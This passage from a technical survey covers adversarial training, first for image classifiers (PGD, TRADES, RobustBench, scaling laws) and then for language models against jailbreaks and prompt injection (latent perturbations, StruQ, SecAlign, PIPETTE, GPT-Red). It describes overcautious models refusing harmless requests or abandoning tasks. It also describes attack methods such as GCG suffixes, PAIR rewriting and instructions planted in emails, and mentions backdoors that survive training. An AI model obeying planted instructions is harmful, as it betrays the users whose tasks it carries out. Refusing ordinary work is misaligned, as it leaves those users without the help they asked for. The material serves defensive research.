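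3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each pixel value, and move the value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the permitted set: if a value is now more than ε from the original, reset it to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and update the weights to reduce it.
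7. Continue with the next batch.

Steps 3 and 4 together are the update xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of 2, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Without the projection, seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14, so the attack can reach the limit of 8 and then change direction.

The weight update in step 6 treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

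Mądry and colleagues also checked how close PGD comes to the worst case. For individual test images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points. The runs ended in many different places but with nearly the same loss, and none reached a much higher one. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiment cannot rule out rare points with higher loss, and taking more steps did make the attack somewhat stronger. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one.

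Robust training also needs a larger network. A robust decision boundary is more complicated than an ordinary one because it has to avoid a small box around every training example, not just pass between the examples. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD on handwritten digits predicted the same digit for every image, although the same networks learned the digits well under ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of their network ten times as wide.

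### What each update costs

An ordinary weight update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each attack step also takes one forward and one backward pass, so ten attack steps followed by a weight update take about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary update.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed count, in which adversarial training with ten attack steps takes nine times as much compute as ordinary training. A full backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, but the backward pass in an attack step takes half that because it needs gradients only for the image, not for the weights. An ordinary update therefore takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes. An adversarial update takes 27: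 20 for the ten attack steps, 1 for a pass over the clean images, and 6 for a final update on both clean and altered images.

Adversarial training therefore extends a one-day training run to nine to eleven days, even with the same network and data. It works best with a larger network and more data, which increase the training time further.

### TRADES and the price of smoothness

The objective of Mądry and colleagues has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, supplied one. They split the robust error, which is the share of inputs on which some permitted change produces a wrong answer, into two parts:

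robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. A toy example shows how far the two parts can conflict. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always push an input into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

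Their method, TRADES, gives each part a term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs on a clean image and on its altered version x′, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ. The attack that generates x′ is designed to increase this difference and does not use the correct label, so a developer can also compute the second term on unlabelled images. PGD has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because both the difference and its gradient are zero at the clean image.

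Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β, using a budget of 0.031, or just under 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same range of β lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for the method of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. Clean accuracy was 84.9% for TRADES and 87.3% for Mądry's method.

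### Choosing the budget, the number of steps and the data

The budget should cover the changes an attacker could make without altering what the image shows. If it is too small, larger changes that preserve the image's content can still fool the classifier. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3, for example, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that value. If the budget is too large, correct classification becomes impossible, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image into a uniform grey.

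Robust accuracy becomes very low well before that point. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with ten attack steps had 47.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255 and 22.3% at 16/255. At 32/255 it had 11.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common classes.

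The attack's computation rises in proportion to the number of steps, and most developers use seven to ten. Training with fewer steps can fail badly; one-step training, described below, is an example.

Extra data has brought the largest recent gains. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers now add millions of synthetic ones from diffusion models, the kind of generator behind most AI image tools. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A 2021 entry trained with a million synthetic images has a robust accuracy of 60.7%. A 2023 entry with the same network design, trained with 20 million images from a better generator, reaches 67.3%. The best entry trained only on CIFAR-10's own images has 58.1%.

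### Progress on RobustBench

The table shows the main steps on the leaderboard as of April 2026. It omits another 2023 entry, which came between the last two rows and raised the record slightly, to 71.07%, by modifying the network Wang and colleagues used.

| Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
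| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Wang and colleagues, 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

One later entry scored higher on AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard and found no model newer than 2024, so the record appears to have stood for about two years. CIFAR-10 is also an easy data set. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, the best entry on RobustBench gets 75.2% of clean images right and 42.7% of attacked ones.

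### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power alone would close the remaining gap. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one formula is

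loss ≈ 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but slowly. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Because training cost grows with N × D, halving both takes roughly 370 times the computing power.

The last term, 0.48, is constant, so the predicted loss cannot fall below it. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy in their runs was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of 89.8%, which is the source of the predicted ceiling near 90%.

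According to the formulas, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their computing budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget to train a network with less than a third as many parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰, which they estimated would keep 25,000 graphics processors of the kind current in 2024 running for 3,000 years.

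That forecast extrapolates roughly a billion times beyond the largest run it is based on, so the exact ceiling is unreliable. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted another formula with a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which converts to about 87%. Both formulas describe only one family of networks and one training recipe, and a more efficient recipe would have different constants. The slow rate of improvement is better supported, because the runs covered a wide range of sizes and the fits also predicted the loss on data sets that were not used to produce them.

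A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formulas or from attacked images that have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the altered images, and the three people then classified the originals. The people were 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%.

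Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had removed or replaced what the label described. In one example, people no longer saw a horse in a picture labelled "horse". In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without these 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rose to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

The score of 90.46% is strikingly close to the predicted ceiling, but this may be partly luck. Three researchers are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network, so an attack designed for people might lower their score. The invalid images are better evidence that some of the missing accuracy comes from a defect in the test. They show that a change of 8/255 designed to fool a robust network can alter what a 32-by-32-pixel picture appears to show, although a random change of that size is hard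 to notice.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually compare a new model with earlier robust models but not with ordinary ones. In July 2026, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of each of the 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with that of the best ordinary model for the same data set and that of an ordinary model of the same architecture. One of the leaderboards limits the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the whole change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. Another uses ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

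| Data set and budget | Robust models | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 length 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The gaps to the best ordinary model overstate how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often use newer architectures. The matched comparison is fairer, but many of the architectures have no published ordinary accuracy, so Bunzel used the accuracy of a related architecture in 94 of 184 cases. The last column excludes those cases, which leaves only ten models for CIFAR-100.

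The averages also include many old models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. The record model's 93.68% is only 1.1 points below the ordinary model on RobustBench. This second comparison understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the record model is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million extra images that an ordinary model could also have used.

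Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on clean inputs depends on how often attacks come. Suppose every error matters equally and a share q of all inputs are attacks. The ordinary model on RobustBench gets 94.78% of the clean inputs right and none of the attacked ones. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues makes fewer errors overall only if q is above about 15%, and the 2024 record model only if q is above about 1.5%. An operator who sees few attacks, none of them very damaging, would have done worse with the 2017 model and might do slightly worse with the 2024 one. If one successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, adversarial training is worthwhile at much smaller values of q.

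### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no training method can avoid the trade-off. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η for one class and −η for the other. With 3,072 weak features, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, η can be as small as 0.054. A single weak feature is then almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of all of them predicts it correctly more than 99% of the time.

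An attacker who may change each feature by 2η, or about 0.11, can make all the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, hardly changes. The attacked input then looks just like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature has the wrong sign, so a classifier has to treat the two alike.

Misleading inputs of this kind make up 5% of the clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of them, because its error rate is only 1%. The same limit applies to attacked inputs that look the same. The strong feature is correct for 95% of inputs, so robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues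 proved that adversarial training produces this classifier in the linear case.

The proof is sound, but researchers dispute whether photographs resemble the constructed task, in which a permitted change can make an input typical of the other class. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) considers the opposite case, in which no permitted change alters the correct answer. Ordinary and adversarial training then have the same best classifier, and both converge to it with unlimited data, so any loss of clean accuracy would come from having too few examples. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) therefore proposes using an ordinary model to label additional images and training the robust model to reproduce those labels under attack.

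According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Nakkiran proposed another explanation, that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust. The small networks that gave the same answer for every digit are consistent with this explanation.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributed the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the training objective. Suppose a clean image has a true probability of 90% of being a cat, and a slightly altered version is more ambiguous, with a true probability of 60%. The usual robust loss trains the model to give the clean image's answer for the altered image, so a model that reported the true probability for both would not minimise it. The paper's loss instead compares the model's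 output for each altered image with the true probabilities for that image. Under this definition, the most accurate model is also the most robust.

The new definition does not help a defender in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where an attacked input is more likely to belong to the other class, judging by the natural data. The definition would therefore count the attacker's preferred answer as correct, even though a malicious file, for example, remains malicious however much it resembles a harmless one. On RobustBench, the method makes only a small difference. With a million synthetic images and the same network design, Pang and colleagues' model has 89.0% clean and 63.4% robust accuracy, while a 2021 model without the new definition has 88.5% and 64.2%.

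Experiments suggest that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy has several causes. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training examples and reduced it when there were many. This counts against a simple shortage of data as the explanation, at least up to the size of the usual data sets. But with hundreds of millions of synthetic images and much larger networks, both clean and robust accuracy have risen well above the 2017 figures, so data and network size must account for a good part of the early loss of clean accuracy. Some of the trade-off still seems inherent at this perturbation size, because a permitted change alters the apparent class of about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set (the 727 invalid images), which limits how far accuracy can improve.

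### Three ways adversarial training fails

*Robust overfitting* is a decline in robust test accuracy when adversarial training goes on for too long. An ordinary deep network can usually keep training after it fits its data perfectly, with little harm to its test accuracy. Rice and colleagues reported in 2020 that in adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then declines on test images, often soon after the developer first lowers the learning rate. Clean test accuracy may keep improving, so a developer who watches only that figure will miss the decline.

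The remedy for overfitting is to attack a held-out set of images regularly during training and keep the weights that did best. Rice and colleagues did this with plain PGD training and got 53.4% robust accuracy on RobustBench, slightly more than TRADES, though with a wider network. Training on new images rather than repeating old ones should also help. In their scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues used almost every synthetic image only once, and found that networks overfitted sooner when the images were of poor quality.

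*Catastrophic overfitting* is a sudden loss of robustness during one-step training. Training against FGSM takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and it can work well. One fast method reaches 43.2% on RobustBench with a fairly small network, nearly as much as Mądry and colleagues got with seven steps and a larger network. But the network can also learn to resist the single-step attack without becoming robust. Its loss surface curves so that the gradient at the clean image no longer points towards the changes that would fool it, a form of gradient masking. Accuracy against FGSM stays high or even jumps, while accuracy against PGD falls to almost nothing, sometimes within a single pass over the data.

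The danger grows with the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement* compares ten-step training on CIFAR-100 with N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds random noise before the step:

| Budget | One-step (N-FGSM) | Ten-step (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 22.7% | 23.8% |
| 16/255 | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| 32/255 | 0.0% | 4.1% |

The lower-compute method loses about a point or less of robust accuracy at the two smaller perturbation budgets, but all of it at the largest. An additional penalty proposed in the same work prevented this collapse and preserved 3.5% robust accuracy. A developer can detect the problem with little extra compute by running a short PGD attack on a few hundred images after each pass over the data.

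Adversarial training also protects poorly against kinds of change that were not part of the training. A model trained at 8/255 per pixel has learned to withstand small changes spread over the whole image. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could use all of it to change one pixel value by 127 brightness steps, almost 16 times the limit used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all trained for the per-pixel limit, under three measures of distance. It reports that the wider test exposed worst-case failures that the usual score does not show.

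Attackers need not keep their changes within any such distance. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent coloured patterns over photographs. The patterns were plainly visible, but six people still classified more than 93% of the pictures correctly at every strength tested. They then fine-tuned three copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with such patterns on half of the training images. The training carried over to patterns with new shapes but not to patterns with new colours. It had included one or two colour schemes, and the models learned to ignore those colours but not coloured patterns in general.

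## Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training for images relies on a perturbation budget, which has no agreed equivalent for text. Counting changed words doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed, because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. Some attacks, such as a web page written by an attacker for a chatbot to read, have no original text to compare against. Developers of language models therefore train against particular kinds of attack, which they choose in advance or find by searching.

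### Searching through text and judging the result

Attacks are harder to search for in text than in images because an attacker can't move a token a small step along the gradient, as they can a pixel value. In a common experiment, the attacker appends a fixed number of tokens to a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix can take about 10⁹⁰ forms. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used search method, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens but still has to run the model on many candidates. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, an early adversarial training method built on GCG, needs 2,570 passes through the model for each attacked example, compared with 20 for a ten-step attack of the kind used on images.

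Success is also harder to define. An image classifier is wrong if its label differs from the correct one, but a language model can reply well or badly in many ways, and the right behaviour depends on the attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and asks for something the developer has forbidden, so the model can refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as email) then has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the text around it to finish the user's task. An agent that stops work whenever a document looks suspicious defeats the attack but leaves that task unfinished.

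Researchers often have another language model grade the replies, and the grades can be wrong. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked replies by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their grader counted as successes may have failed.

For jailbreaks, training keeps the min-max structure used for images but needs a different loss. If p is the probability that the model assigns to a reply, the loss is

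−log p(refusal | attacked request) + log p(harmful reply | attacked request) − log p(good reply | ordinary request)

The attacker looks for the change that makes the harmful reply most likely. The first two terms train the model to refuse anyway. The third term keeps the model useful, because without that term the model may learn to refuse everything.

### Fine-tuning on a fixed collection

The approach that takes the least work is to collect attacks once and fine-tune the model on them. In *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that such collections are too small, so models quickly overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

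Xhonneux and colleagues found a similar problem in a model trained with R2D2, which searches for new suffixes during training but attaches them to a fixed list of harmful requests. Most of those requests were blunt commands, so the model learned to refuse blunt commands, including a harmless one to tell a story. It still answered polite versions of the same requests, even harmful ones. Common benchmarks didn't reveal this because testers usually run them without chat formatting, and the model refused much more readily with it.

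### Perturbing internal representations

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that an attacker can change gradually, like pixel values. Xhonneux and colleagues used this to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. They let the attacker move each token's embedding by a limited distance, found a harmful change in ten gradient steps, and trained the model to refuse despite it. The limit was between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. The altered embeddings generally match no real words, so the method is useful only if the trained model also resists attacks made of real text.

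Training with these perturbations largely protected models against text attacks too. One such attack, PAIR, has a second language model rewrite a request repeatedly. On 40 harmful requests, it succeeded 10% of the time against a model trained this way and 40% of the time against the R2D2 model. Fine-tuning another model on the same data without the perturbations did not make it more robust. The whole training run took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. But PAIR still succeeded often against two of the other models, and larger perturbations still made models less useful as well as more robust. At the extreme, Xhonneux and colleagues produced robust models that had lost all ability on a general-knowledge test.

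Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the model's hidden layers as well, a method called latent adversarial training. They expected this to remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly, because deeper layers represent more abstract features. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit for each. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. "Refusal training" is fine-tuning on a fixed set of harmful requests. The last column shows results when perturbations of both the embeddings and the hidden layers are added.

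| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Suffix found by GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone helped against three of these attacks and made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding the perturbations took nine times as much computation and lowered the score on the general-knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still bypassed the hardened model with manual attacks.

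They also used the method to weaken backdoors without knowing the trigger. Ordinary adversarial training does this unreliably, and in an earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues it strengthened a backdoor.

Later work has tried to explain and broaden the approach. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theory of why perturbing embeddings during training protects against text attacks. *MixAT* (2025) adds some text attacks to the embedding attacks, with a similar running time. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that latent training covers too few kinds of harmful behaviour, and proposes drawing out a wider range without specifying harmful replies in advance.

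### Training models to separate instructions from data

Programmers prevent SQL injection, the similar attack on databases, by sending the command and the data separately. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, tried to do the same for language models, in two parts:

1. A program in front of the model marks off the instruction and the data with reserved tokens. It deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot forge them.
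2. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in this format. About half are ordinary. In the rest, the data contain a second, unrelated instruction, and the correct reply answers only the first. Half of these altered examples also imitate the start of a new exchange.

The altered examples come from existing data and need no search, so they add little computation to training. On Llama-7B, the strongest hand-written attacks succeeded 96% of the time without the defence and at most 1% of the time with it. Attacks that search for a working text succeeded more often against the defence. The success rate of Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which uses a language model to write injections, fell from 97% to 9%, and that of GCG fell from 97% to 58%. The quality of ordinary replies hardly changed.

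Chen, Piet and colleagues think the difference arises because searches tailor the injection to the user's task, whereas the training examples used unrelated instructions. Of the injections that TAP generated against the defended models, 68% were closely related in meaning to the user's instruction. The comparison with databases is also limited, because database software enforces the separation by design, while StruQ relies partly on what the model has learned. StruQ's first part prevents forged markers, but the model may still follow an instruction in the data.

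A successor, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of replies, making the reply that answers the user more likely relative to the one that obeys the planted instruction. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that this badly damaged larger models used as agents. SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the training data's input, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent is often the user's request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email and bank payments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks. When about half of the planted instructions were put at the beginning instead, it completed 84.5%, compared with 59.8% for the original model. The researchers did not see this gain over the original in other models and could not fully explain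 it.

The model also wrote its own example replies for the training. Training it on replies from GPT-5, a stronger model, gave much weaker protection, perhaps because some of the training went into copying GPT-5's style. On another benchmark, attacks succeeded 28.5% of the time after training on GPT-5's replies, compared with 0.5% after training on the model's own.

With both changes, pre-written attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. On a different benchmark, GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1%. GCG needs the model's gradients, which outsiders cannot normally get from a commercial chatbot, but they can compute Meta-SecAlign's because its parameters are public. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues state that prompt injection is not solved.

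### More attacks, less protection

Developers can also train a language model to write the attacks. They use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and they reward the attacker whenever the target model obeys a planted instruction. They then train the target to resist every attack that worked. An attacker with more successes would presumably supply better training data.

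He and colleagues tested this assumption in November 2026 with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three new attacks, one pre-written and two that could try about 250 injections per task. Under whichever attack did best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

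They repeated the comparison with a second model and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies recorded correct actions. The table also includes their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

| Hijacked tasks out of 40 | RL-Hammer data | PISmith data | PIPETTE-Red data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
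| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger PISmith collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but two of those gaps are only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 19 and 11 is weak evidence, because two equally vulnerable models would show a gap at least that large in roughly 6% to 11% of comparisons of this size, depending on the statistical test. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose ones on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the original Qwen3-4B. The results give good reason to doubt that more attacks mean better protection, but they do not establish that PISmith's data are worse.

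Supervised fine-tuning made the agents less capable. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and about 16% after supervised fine-tuning on either of the two older collections. This loss of capability may also have made the agents harder to hijack, which would explain some of their apparent safety in the table.

He and colleagues blame the PISmith result at least partly on a lack of variety. Once an attacker finds a strategy that works, it can earn its reward by repeating it on every task. Both tools include terms meant to encourage variety, but they respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their attacker satisfied such a term by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, concludes that vendors who advertise thousands of successful test attacks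 should also have to show how many were really different.

### Rewarding new strategies

To measure the variety of attacks, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then condensed these descriptions into 32 basic strategies. For each new attack, a second language model scored from 0 to 1 how fully the known strategies explained it. On a set of attacks that none of the tools had seen, the score for RL-Hammer's strategies levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's score stagnated or fell. PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60.

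PIPETTE-Red builds the score into the attacker's reward. Besides the usual reward for success, a working attack earns

1 − (score for how fully known strategies explain it)

and a failed attack earns nothing extra. A working attack that scores 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, and one that scores 0.2 earns 0.8. The system updates its list of strategies every 25 training steps, so a strategy stops earning much once it is familiar.

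Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks led to the fewest hijacked tasks in all four comparisons. Its collection of 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B was also the largest, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. He et al. caution that the tools also differed in how they sampled attacks, that nobody has checked the scores against human judgement, and that low variety may not be the only cause of the gap.

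PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to a whole task, and the score is zero whether the agent followed the attacker's instructions or abandoned the task. PIPETTE trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the data contain instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on individual tokens, by comparing the probability the model assigns to each one when instructed to ignore the injection and when instructed to follow it. With these additions, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9% before training.

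On the 40 hard tasks, the stronger of the two searches hijacked the original Qwen3.6-27B in 70% of cases and the PIPETTE-trained version in 5%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters and its instructions were not tailored to PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker would probably succeed more often.

### GPT-Red and self-play at OpenAI

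PIPETTE trains its attacker against a fixed target. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues described a much larger system in which the attacker and the defenders learn together, which they call self-play. Each round runs roughly as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. The attacker, GPT-Red, may edit one piece of outside content, such as an email or a search result. It tries out drafts on the defender and revises them.
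3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing content that a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender meets the final attack while doing its task. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and trained it with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent commercial models.

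Like He and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacks lacked variety. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weakness. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained by self-play became more robust to new attacks than defenders trained against an attacker that did not learn.

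GPT-Red also found more working attacks than human testers had in scenarios from a 2025 public competition. In a trial on a real system, it tricked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting a price, ordering an item and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and tested the result in several ways:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
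| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | Resisted all of them |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the same scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks imitating the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The last row is the hardest test, because OpenAI trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also left agentic coding out of this training. Grading errors made some of these scores too low, but GPT-5.6 clearly still failed fairly often. The under-4% figure is an average over attempts, so an attacker who keeps trying would succeed more often.

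GPT-Red produced most of these attacks, so the tests are weaker evidence of how GPT-5.6 would fare against attackers who work differently. The human-written attacks are an exception, but they predate GPT-5.6, so their authors could not adapt them to it. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement.

There is little comparable evidence for other companies. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training with reinforcement learning, and He and colleagues cite Google's work on defending Gemini, but neither paper gives figures for the effect. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested Google's models with pre-written attacks. On AgentDojo, the attacks succeeded 27.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. On a test of simpler instruction-following,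 the rates were 76.9% and 74.6%. These figures reflect whatever defences Google had in place, so they do not show what adversarial training contributed.

### How far the protection extends

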